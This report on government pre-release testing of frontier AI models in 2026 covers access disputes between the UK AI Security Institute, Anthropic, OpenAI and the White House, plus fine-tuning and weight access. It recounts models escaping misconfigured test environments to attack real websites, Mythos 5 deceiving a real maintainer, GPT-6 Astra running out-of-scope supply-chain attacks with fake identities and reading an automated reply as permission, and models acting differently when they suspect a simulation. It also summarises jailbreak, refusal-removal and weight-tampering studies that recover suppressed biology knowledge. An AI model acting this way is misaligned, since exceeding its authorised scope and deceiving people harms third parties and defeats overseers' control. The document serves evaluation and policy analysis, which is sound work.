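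Like AISI, Irregular, a private security company that tests models for OpenAI, lost control of a model that month. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a misconfigured environment had given models internet access they were not supposed to have. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one. Irregular paused its evaluations. Anthropic traced four incidents involving its models to evaluations built by a single outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a similar misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In those tests, too, Claude was running without its cyber safeguards, which Anthropic called standard practice.

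In these cases, Irregular and Anthropic's partner connected models to the internet by accident, whereas AISI did it on purpose, a difference that matters for blame.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July, which it disclosed at the end of August, and later resumed them. AISI's runs with Mythos 5 began two days after the halt, so the halt evidently did not reach every tester.

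AISI's incident report gave no date for restarting its own tests. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, using methods that drew on earlier incidents, so it was probably running models without classifiers again within about five weeks. If OpenAI's review made the company more reluctant to remove safeguards for AISI, that reluctance was too brief to be noticeable.

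Investigating why Mythos 5 behaved as it did took longer. AISI published its own examination on 23 October, and Anthropic said it planned to assess the same transcripts.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with its cyber classifiers off. It built the target and simulated the software projects, developers and internet services around it, so the model had no access to anything real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported on the results, which AISI published on 28 September.

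Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. During these attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Mythos 5 had done something very similar to a real maintainer in July.

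AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. AISI's explanation from the summer, that nobody had told the agents where to stop, therefore accounts for only some of the behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI must therefore have been able to read at least some of Astra's reasoning, in full or in summary, whereas in its 2025 sabotage tests it could not read GPT-5's full chain of thought.

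OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in Astra's system card that the model was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

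Both sets of results may well be right, because they describe different situations. Most of OpenAI's tasks were ordinary work in which going out of bounds brings little advantage. AISI gave the model a hard hacking problem, removed the filter and offered it a tempting way around. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra goes out of bounds in general. OpenAI's figures are more useful to a company deciding whether to let Astra into its code base, and AISI's to a government worried about what an agent does under pressure.

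The main limitation AISI named was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the simulation was fake, a problem that had also made the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 harder to interpret. This could have made an attack either less or more likely, since a model that suspects a simulation may also be more willing to attack. Based on the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI said only that it was possible Astra would try the same thing outside the simulation. AISI also acknowledged that a test built around past incidents will not find a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown.

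### A range that was supposed to last

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has modern defences and no planted route in. The models had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division.

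GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved it in the 11 runs that finished. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, still far above anything AISI had measured on the easier range in the spring.

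The safeguards were off here too, and AISI again made a mistake in the setup. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside, though they still had no login credentials. The range also lacked human defenders and had one of Windows' main protections turned off for technical reasons. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI regards the results as a minimum because bigger budgets, better tools or a human guiding the model could improve on them.

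This time AISI kept the internet off throughout. After the July incident, it had said it left the connection open so that agents could fetch their own tools. The Astra models wrote or repaired the tools they needed, and AISI still got the strongest cyber result it had published. Testers do not seem to need a live internet connection to show that models are dangerous, at least when the models are this capable.

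AISI published its result on 1 December, about two weeks after customers could first use GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The version available to customers had what OpenAI described as tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The prime minister saw the findings before they were published.

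## Testers outside the United States, June to November 2026

AISI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before release because OpenAI was willing to share it and, according to the British government, the White House no longer objected. Until the summer of 2026, access had mostly been decided between the company and the tester, but from June onwards the tester's nationality also mattered.

### The June export directive

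On 12 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Fable is the version of Anthropic's strongest model for ordinary customers, and Mythos is a less restricted version for vetted users.

US officials had found a jailbreak, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika. Anthropic described it as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but complied and suspended both models for all users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The ban covered foreigners abroad and those working at American AI companies. This was an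 odd response to a jailbreak, because the same trick works for Americans, so the ban reduced the number of people who could use the flaw without fixing it.

Four days later, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). A peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to respond. The European Commission said security was a shared problem and the measures should not discriminate against partners.

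The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. ITPro reported that, to get them lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more access to its models before release.

Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected American organisations after a US government review, but AISI was running it by 25 July, when the test that went wrong began. For a while, a British government tester therefore had access to a model that was unavailable to British companies. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) asked why access to the next version was different.

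### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had.

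The FT called Anthropic's decision to skip UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1 the first time anyone had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That is doubtful because Google, by its own account, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the public could use it, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2024 that three major developers had failed to provide access to their latest models. ITPro's narrower claim, that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, is more plausible.

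Missing the tests mattered more for Mythos 5.1 than for most models. In one of Anthropic's own simulations, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, Ticong reported. Anthropic warned that the figures do not predict real-world behaviour. AISI could not check whether the new model was better, though it was unusually well placed to do so because it had watched Mythos 5 deceive a software maintainer in July.

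AISI did have a partial substitute in Fable 5.1, which came out on the same day, is generally available, and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. But Fable blocks the sensitive cyber and biology work that Mythos allows. Its predecessor, Fable 5, also passed "high risk" questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.1 does the same, a tester who asks it to break into a network may be measuring a different model.

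Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. It did not seem to be avoiding outside scrutiny in general. On 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic also kept the model from every other foreign organisation, which makes it less likely that AISI was left out because of how it handled the July test.

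AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. He said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model, but added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained on 7 September that AISI took almost two months to respond to a request to meet the committee, and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

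This written statement to Parliament by a named official is the best evidence about the episode, though it explains very little. Anthropic had told AISI where the limit was but, according to Bloomberg, never explained the reason for it.

A government source told the Financial Times that British national security officials were worried that AISI might stop getting the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic was acting at the Trump administration's request, though they had no confirmation at the time. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

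Commentators disagreed about what Britain should conclude. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI, so keeping a model from AISI means the stronger tester doesn't examine it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions. He argued that the US government sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

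### The request to wait

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

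Politico's report of the request relied on unnamed sources, including a senior administration official who defended the request. On 25 September an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. The accounts from officials of two governments are decent evidence that the request was made, but its terms are unclear. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies to withhold their models, while Bloomberg wrote that the administration "told" them to. Without the text of the request, outsiders cannot tell which verb is more accurate.

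It is also unclear which models were affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that it had kept any of them from AISI. The models were on the market by the time the story appeared, so AISI could at least use the public versions.

The American official explained that the government wanted to check new models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said that the developers are American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

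Some of these models find unknown flaws in widely used software, and whoever gets one first can use it to attack or defend. A government that gives the model to a foreign agency before patching its own networks is trusting both the agency's intentions and its security. AISI had lost control of two American models in July.

The claim about policy is harder to accept, because AISI had access to Fable and Mythos before their June release and to GPT-6 Astra before its September release. OpenAI says it submitted Astra for American review, so the Americans may have reviewed it first. But if US officials insisted on going first with every model, it is unclear why AISI learned of this from Anthropic's refusal in September. The reason also doesn't fit Mythos 5.1 especially well, since American organisations had been using that model for more than three weeks.

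Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a British government spokesperson, who responded that Britain would keep working with the US on testing and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone." In private, officials were more worried about harm to Britain's own security, and to its economy if British firms fell behind in access to the best models.

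Going second can also reduce testing time. If the US government used the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and AISI then got 20 business days (four weeks), the developer would have to hold a finished model for about 58 days. A company racing its rivals won't do that often, so it would probably either let the two governments test at once or release the model as soon as US testing ended. A rule about who goes first can therefore end pre-release testing for the second tester even if no one refuses it access.

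### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying from Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" was consistent with ministers never having confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV Profit.

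Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. He did not name the others, according to The Indian Express.

The Gemini 4 Argon example proves little about the dispute, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and no report had said that Google was withholding anything. Google had also announced the model on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today, so AISI may have been testing a model that some customers already had.

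The better evidence came seven weeks later, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI, at least, was sharing models before release at that point, though it may never have stopped.

Narayan didn't mention Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and neither AISI nor Anthropic said in September whether AISI would get it later. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the follow-up study of the July incident published on 23 October, still examined Mythos 5. AISI may have received Mythos 5.1 since then without announcing it, because the government's policy is not to comment on which models it tests, but nothing public shows that it did.

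| Model | What AISI had before release | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable (Anthropic, June) | Access to both | A minister, in the Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 1 September) | Nothing | AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Access, classifiers off | AISI |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 22 September) | Not stated | |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI, 22 September) | Not stated | |
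| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, 30 September) | Testing under way by 12 October | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | Access to a pre-release version | OpenAI |

Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last. He replied that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

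That is a large concession from the minister responsible. The British account describes conversations, and no published agreement would stop the White House from making the same request about the next model.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

In July, Narayan had defended the voluntary system to Byrne's committee. He said that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, but that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By 23 September, AISI's access was in question, but the government's position had barely changed. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

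Supporters of a law saw the Mythos 5.1 decision as proof of their case. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Preston Byrne, a lawyer arguing from the American side, thought Britain had already regulated too much and suggested it might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship".

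In October OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs how they would respond to a warning from AISI or the intelligence services. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said his company would investigate at once and, if it controlled the model, could stop training it, pause its deployment or decide not to release it. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report on the hearing, also notes that both men said their companies cannot always switch off a model that someone else is hosting.

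These promises have some value, but each company would decide for itself what counts as convincing. They also depend on AISI having access to the model, since it can hardly warn Anthropic about dangers in Mythos 5.1 that it has had no chance to look for.

In November, Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee identified ten weaknesses, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. MPs had heard that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

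The committee doesn't want AISI to do the enforcing. A separate regulator would have powers to:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit a deployment
- suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control

AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept. Separating these jobs would help AISI keep developers' cooperation. Developers share prototypes and weaknesses with AISI partly because it can't punish them, and they would be more guarded with a body that could use the same material to block a launch. The drawback is that the regulator would depend on AISI for expertise, and companies would know that anything AISI learned might reach the regulator.

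eWeek raises a drafting problem that the July incident made concrete. A law would have to say whether the test covers only the base model or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and network access. Mythos 5 with no internet connection could not have contacted anybody. A law covering only the base model would miss the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, while one covering every configuration might require a new test each time a company added a tool.

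Compulsory testing might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament can stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, so it had no sales to lose. If the White House forbids a company to share a model, the company has to choose between American and British law, and an American company will nearly always choose American law. Britain could threaten to bar the company's other products, but British firms and government departments use them, and officials were already worried about falling behind.

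A law would help more with a company that is reluctant or late, or that calls a public launch "experimental". Those cases have been common enough since 2023 to justify a law. It might also give American companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, because they would want to keep selling in Britain. But the reversal in October came from diplomacy, and a British law could just as easily have made that diplomacy harder.

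On 30 November Burnham released a letter in which AISI told him that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was still asking companies to be open about their models, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI from the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the amount for testing. Also on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would voluntarily delay the next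 stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported.

### The European route

The European Union has the kind of legal power that Britain is debating. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a developer is complying when its documents don't show this clearly, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

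Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the fine could be up to €1.5 billion. AISI can't impose a comparable penalty.

The article doesn't mention helpful-only models, chain of thought or weights, so the Commission would have to argue that "other technical means" covers them. The Commission's power is also meant for investigating particular models when there is a reason to, whereas AISI's arrangements are meant for routine tests before launch.

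The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers routine testing. Signatories should give evaluators, including outside ones, appropriate access to the model, information about it and time, but what counts as appropriate varies with the risk and the kind of test. The most specific figure in the code is the 20 business days mentioned earlier, and Charnock and colleagues' access levels were meant to make the rest more precise. Developers also find the outside evaluators themselves, so a company could comply by using an American tester without giving any government access.

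The EU's one well-documented success came through talks. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of discussion, and its report mentions no formal demand for the model. The discussions must have started before August, when the Commission still had no power to fine anyone for refusing, and Article 92 gives its powers to the Commission, not to ENISA. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the model that mattered most that month, so on that model the EU was no better off than Britain, which has no such law.

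The Commission might have an argument for access to the model underlying Mythos 5.1. The act covers models that companies place on the European market, and Anthropic had not placed Mythos 5.1 there. But Fable 5.1 runs on the same underlying model, so if Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could try to demand access on that basis. This argument is untested, and it would face the same American objection.

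Enforcement also needs people who can do the tests. In April, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) contrasted AISI with the Commission's AI Office. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and it can pay technical experts double an ordinary civil servant's salary. The AI Office offered its specialists contracts renewable each year for up to six years, and its post of lead scientific adviser had been vacant since late 2024. Farrell wants each side to adopt the other's strength. That seems right, though neither strength would have given testers access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

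### Japan, Singapore and the rest

Other countries' institutes have received much less access, as far as is publicly known. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation on evaluation methods with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. The international network of institutes has run joint tests since November 2024. The first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. The second, which Singapore helped lead in 2025, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in several languages, and both models were also public.

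Released models suit these exercises because the institutes were checking whether different teams, working in different languages, get the same answer from the same test, which requires a model everyone can run. But the results are little evidence of what a developer would give Tokyo or Singapore before a launch. De Zoete's letter answers this for Mythos 5.1, because "no organisation outside the US" includes all of these institutes.

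Burnham's offer on 30 November to open AISI's expertise to other countries could help smaller institutes more than another memorandum would. AISI can share its methods, its software and perhaps some of its findings, but it can't pass on a model that belongs to an American company. If the US government objects to AISI having early access to a model, it will object even more to AISI sharing the results.

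## Fine-tuning and weights

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 was about whether AISI could query a model at all. Fine-tuning a model or holding its weights requires much more access, and governments seem to have had very little of either kind. None of the accounts described so far from developers, testing bodies or the press mentions a government tester who could fine-tune an unreleased proprietary model or held its weights.

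### One refusal and one unanswered request

Britain asked for model weights in 2023 and was refused, TIME reported. According to its chief scientist, AISI still had no access to weights at the end of 2024. It is not stated whether AISI has asked again since then.

In October 2024 AISI asked developers for a fine-tuning API, and none of the later accounts includes a company's answer. AISI lists fine-tuning among its methods, but it may fine-tune only models whose weights are public. When Brundage and colleagues listed the deepest testing arrangements they knew of in January 2026, they did not include fine-tuning. This omission is the best evidence that such access was rare or absent, though it isn't conclusive because developers could have arranged access privately.

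Once a model is on sale, a government can use whatever fine-tuning service the developer sells to customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, shows that these services covered few models in late 2025. Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. The institute listed none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, the companies' leading models at the time.

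### Claude in a top-secret environment

Two cases come closer, and both involve the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The first was a test of whether Claude 3 Sonnet would give away dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic said that NNSA had been red-teaming the model since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A pilot programme running to February 2025 let NNSA do the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

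With the model inside a classified environment, NNSA's staff could presumably ask it about real weapons. In 2023, British testers had asked about harmless viruses as a workaround.

Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, but Axios did not report who held the weights. A model can't run without its weights, so a copy was almost certainly on a classified system, most likely a cloud that Amazon runs for secret government work. In that case, the weights were on a contractor's machines, and NNSA's testers queried the model much as any other tester would. Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions fine-tuning. Both models were already on sale when NNSA tested them, so this was not pre-deployment testing.

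The partnership was meant partly to evaluate Claude and partly to prepare it for government use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described it as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings. The work also improved the public product. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year before the two sides began developing safeguards together. They built a classifier that separates harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in testing. Anthropic would probably not have built it as well alone, because NNSA knows which questions a weapons-builder would ask.

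### o3 at Los Alamos

The second case did put a frontier model's weights on a government computer, but for researchers to use rather than for testing. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories would share it. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

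Keating (2026), in the news site Vox's article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage.

The laboratory, which a contractor runs for NNSA, therefore had o3's weights on its own machine. Whether its staff could open, copy or fine-tune the files is unstated. The laboratory listed research on plutonium ageing and on guardrails against biological threats among Venado's uses. It did not describe any test of o3, though it said earlier projects with OpenAI had assessed the reasoning of the company's models. OpenAI had released o3 in April, so any test at Los Alamos would have come too late to affect the launch.

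OpenAI accepted the risk of letting weights leave its own servers when it sent them to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory where the model would be useful. This weakens the argument that a developer can never do so. But a testing body would need new weights for every checkpoint, and its findings might delay a launch, so a company could reasonably share weights with the laboratory but not with testers.

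### What fine-tuning reveals

A tester who can only prompt a model sees only the behaviour those prompts draw out. Nobody can try every prompt, so the model's worst behaviour may go unseen. Fine-tuning changes the model itself to bring out hidden abilities.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included two researchers from AISI, started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove its knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

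They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven kinds of attack. Five searched for prompts, and the other six altered the model's activations or weights. The test was a multiple-choice biology exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The table shows the best version from four of the eight methods, along with its score on a general conversation test, which measures whether the model was still useful.

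| Version of the model | Exam score, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation test, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

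A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting worked, because the best prompt attack raised the score by only two points. Tampering raised it by 40, nearly to its original level, which showed that the model had kept most of the knowledge. The only method that resisted tampering made the model nearly useless for other tasks. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples, and against six of the eight methods, a single weight update recovered more than 25 points.

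These results matter even for models that stay on a developer's servers. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. If fine-tuning can't bring out an ability, a new jailbreak probably won't either, so fine-tuning gives testers a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks could do. AISI's researchers then tried prompt attacks they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and the pattern held for 60 versions.

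The five exceptions show that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper limit. The 65 versions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all of them came from the same small model and most were snapshots of the same few training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried something similar on a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff tried to make this one, the larger of the two, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a skilled team that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The staff trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it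 further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking.

The first step brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left the model's general ability intact. This made a large difference on biology tests where refusals had masked the model's knowledge. On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the version due for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than experts, who got about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

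OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with a helpful-only version of o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version got through any of five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove. The model failed for more general reasons, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

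According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they may not have brought out all of the model's capabilities, partly because their training data was small and included only 264 hacking exercises. But the weights are now public, so any testing body with enough computing power can check OpenAI's conclusion. To run the same check on a closed model like GPT-5, it would need OpenAI's permission.

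### How far a helpful-only model will do instead

Government testers received helpful-only models in 2025, and OpenAI's study suggests that fine-tuning would not have taught them much more. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so a tester with a helpful-only model and good tools would get most of them without any training. In hacking, even the ordinary o3 would have been enough, since it refused only 0.7% of the time. The study used the helpful-only o3 as a proxy for the most that an attacker could get out of the closed model.

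The unlearning experiments show where a helpful-only version fails as a substitute. If the developer has suppressed dangerous knowledge as well as training the model to refuse, the suppression may survive in the helpful-only version. After representation rerouting, the small Llama model scored 26%, and a tester would have reported that it had little knowledge of biology. Removing refusals would not have helped, because they did not cause the low score. A model that deliberately does badly on tests creates the same difficulty, as does a carelessly made helpful-only version, since the tester cannot independently find out what the model should be able to do.

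How well a helpful-only model substitutes for fine-tuning therefore depends on what the developer did during training. OpenAI halved the amount of biology-related data in part of gpt-oss's training, but this had no substantial effect on its biology scores compared with o4-mini, whose training had no such reduction. If developers keep relying mainly on refusals and classifiers, a helpful-only model with its classifiers off, good tools and enough time will probably show most of what a model can do. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes mostly from one 2025 model that struggled with long tasks of any kind, while the models of late 2026 complete AISI's simulated networks unaided. Extra training might add more to these newer models, or even less.

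### Models anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, government testers have all of this access without asking, and so does everyone else. The AI Security Institute explains that a company that keeps its weights can add content filters and control who uses the model, while anyone can modify a downloaded model without oversight and strip its safeguards quickly and cheaply. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common set of tests for this kind of tampering, puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. A developer can't recall weights after releasing them, so tampering tests are most useful before release. But Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention any such tests.

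CAISI has used its freedom mainly on Chinese models. In autumn 2025 NIST published CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and, in 2026, GLM-5.2. It could run such models on machines it controlled for as long as it liked, without showing the developers its questions, and publish its findings without negotiating.

NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap may partly reflect filters that American companies run on their own servers, since a downloaded model has only its training to protect it. But an attacker who downloaded the model would also get it without such filters. CAISI, the NIST center that ran the tests, also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.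 When CAISI ran a model itself, it could rule out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause of those responses.

Holding the weights would also let CAISI fine-tune these models, which matters for comparisons. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, they fine-tuned only gpt-oss and acknowledged that this understated the Chinese models' worst-case capabilities.

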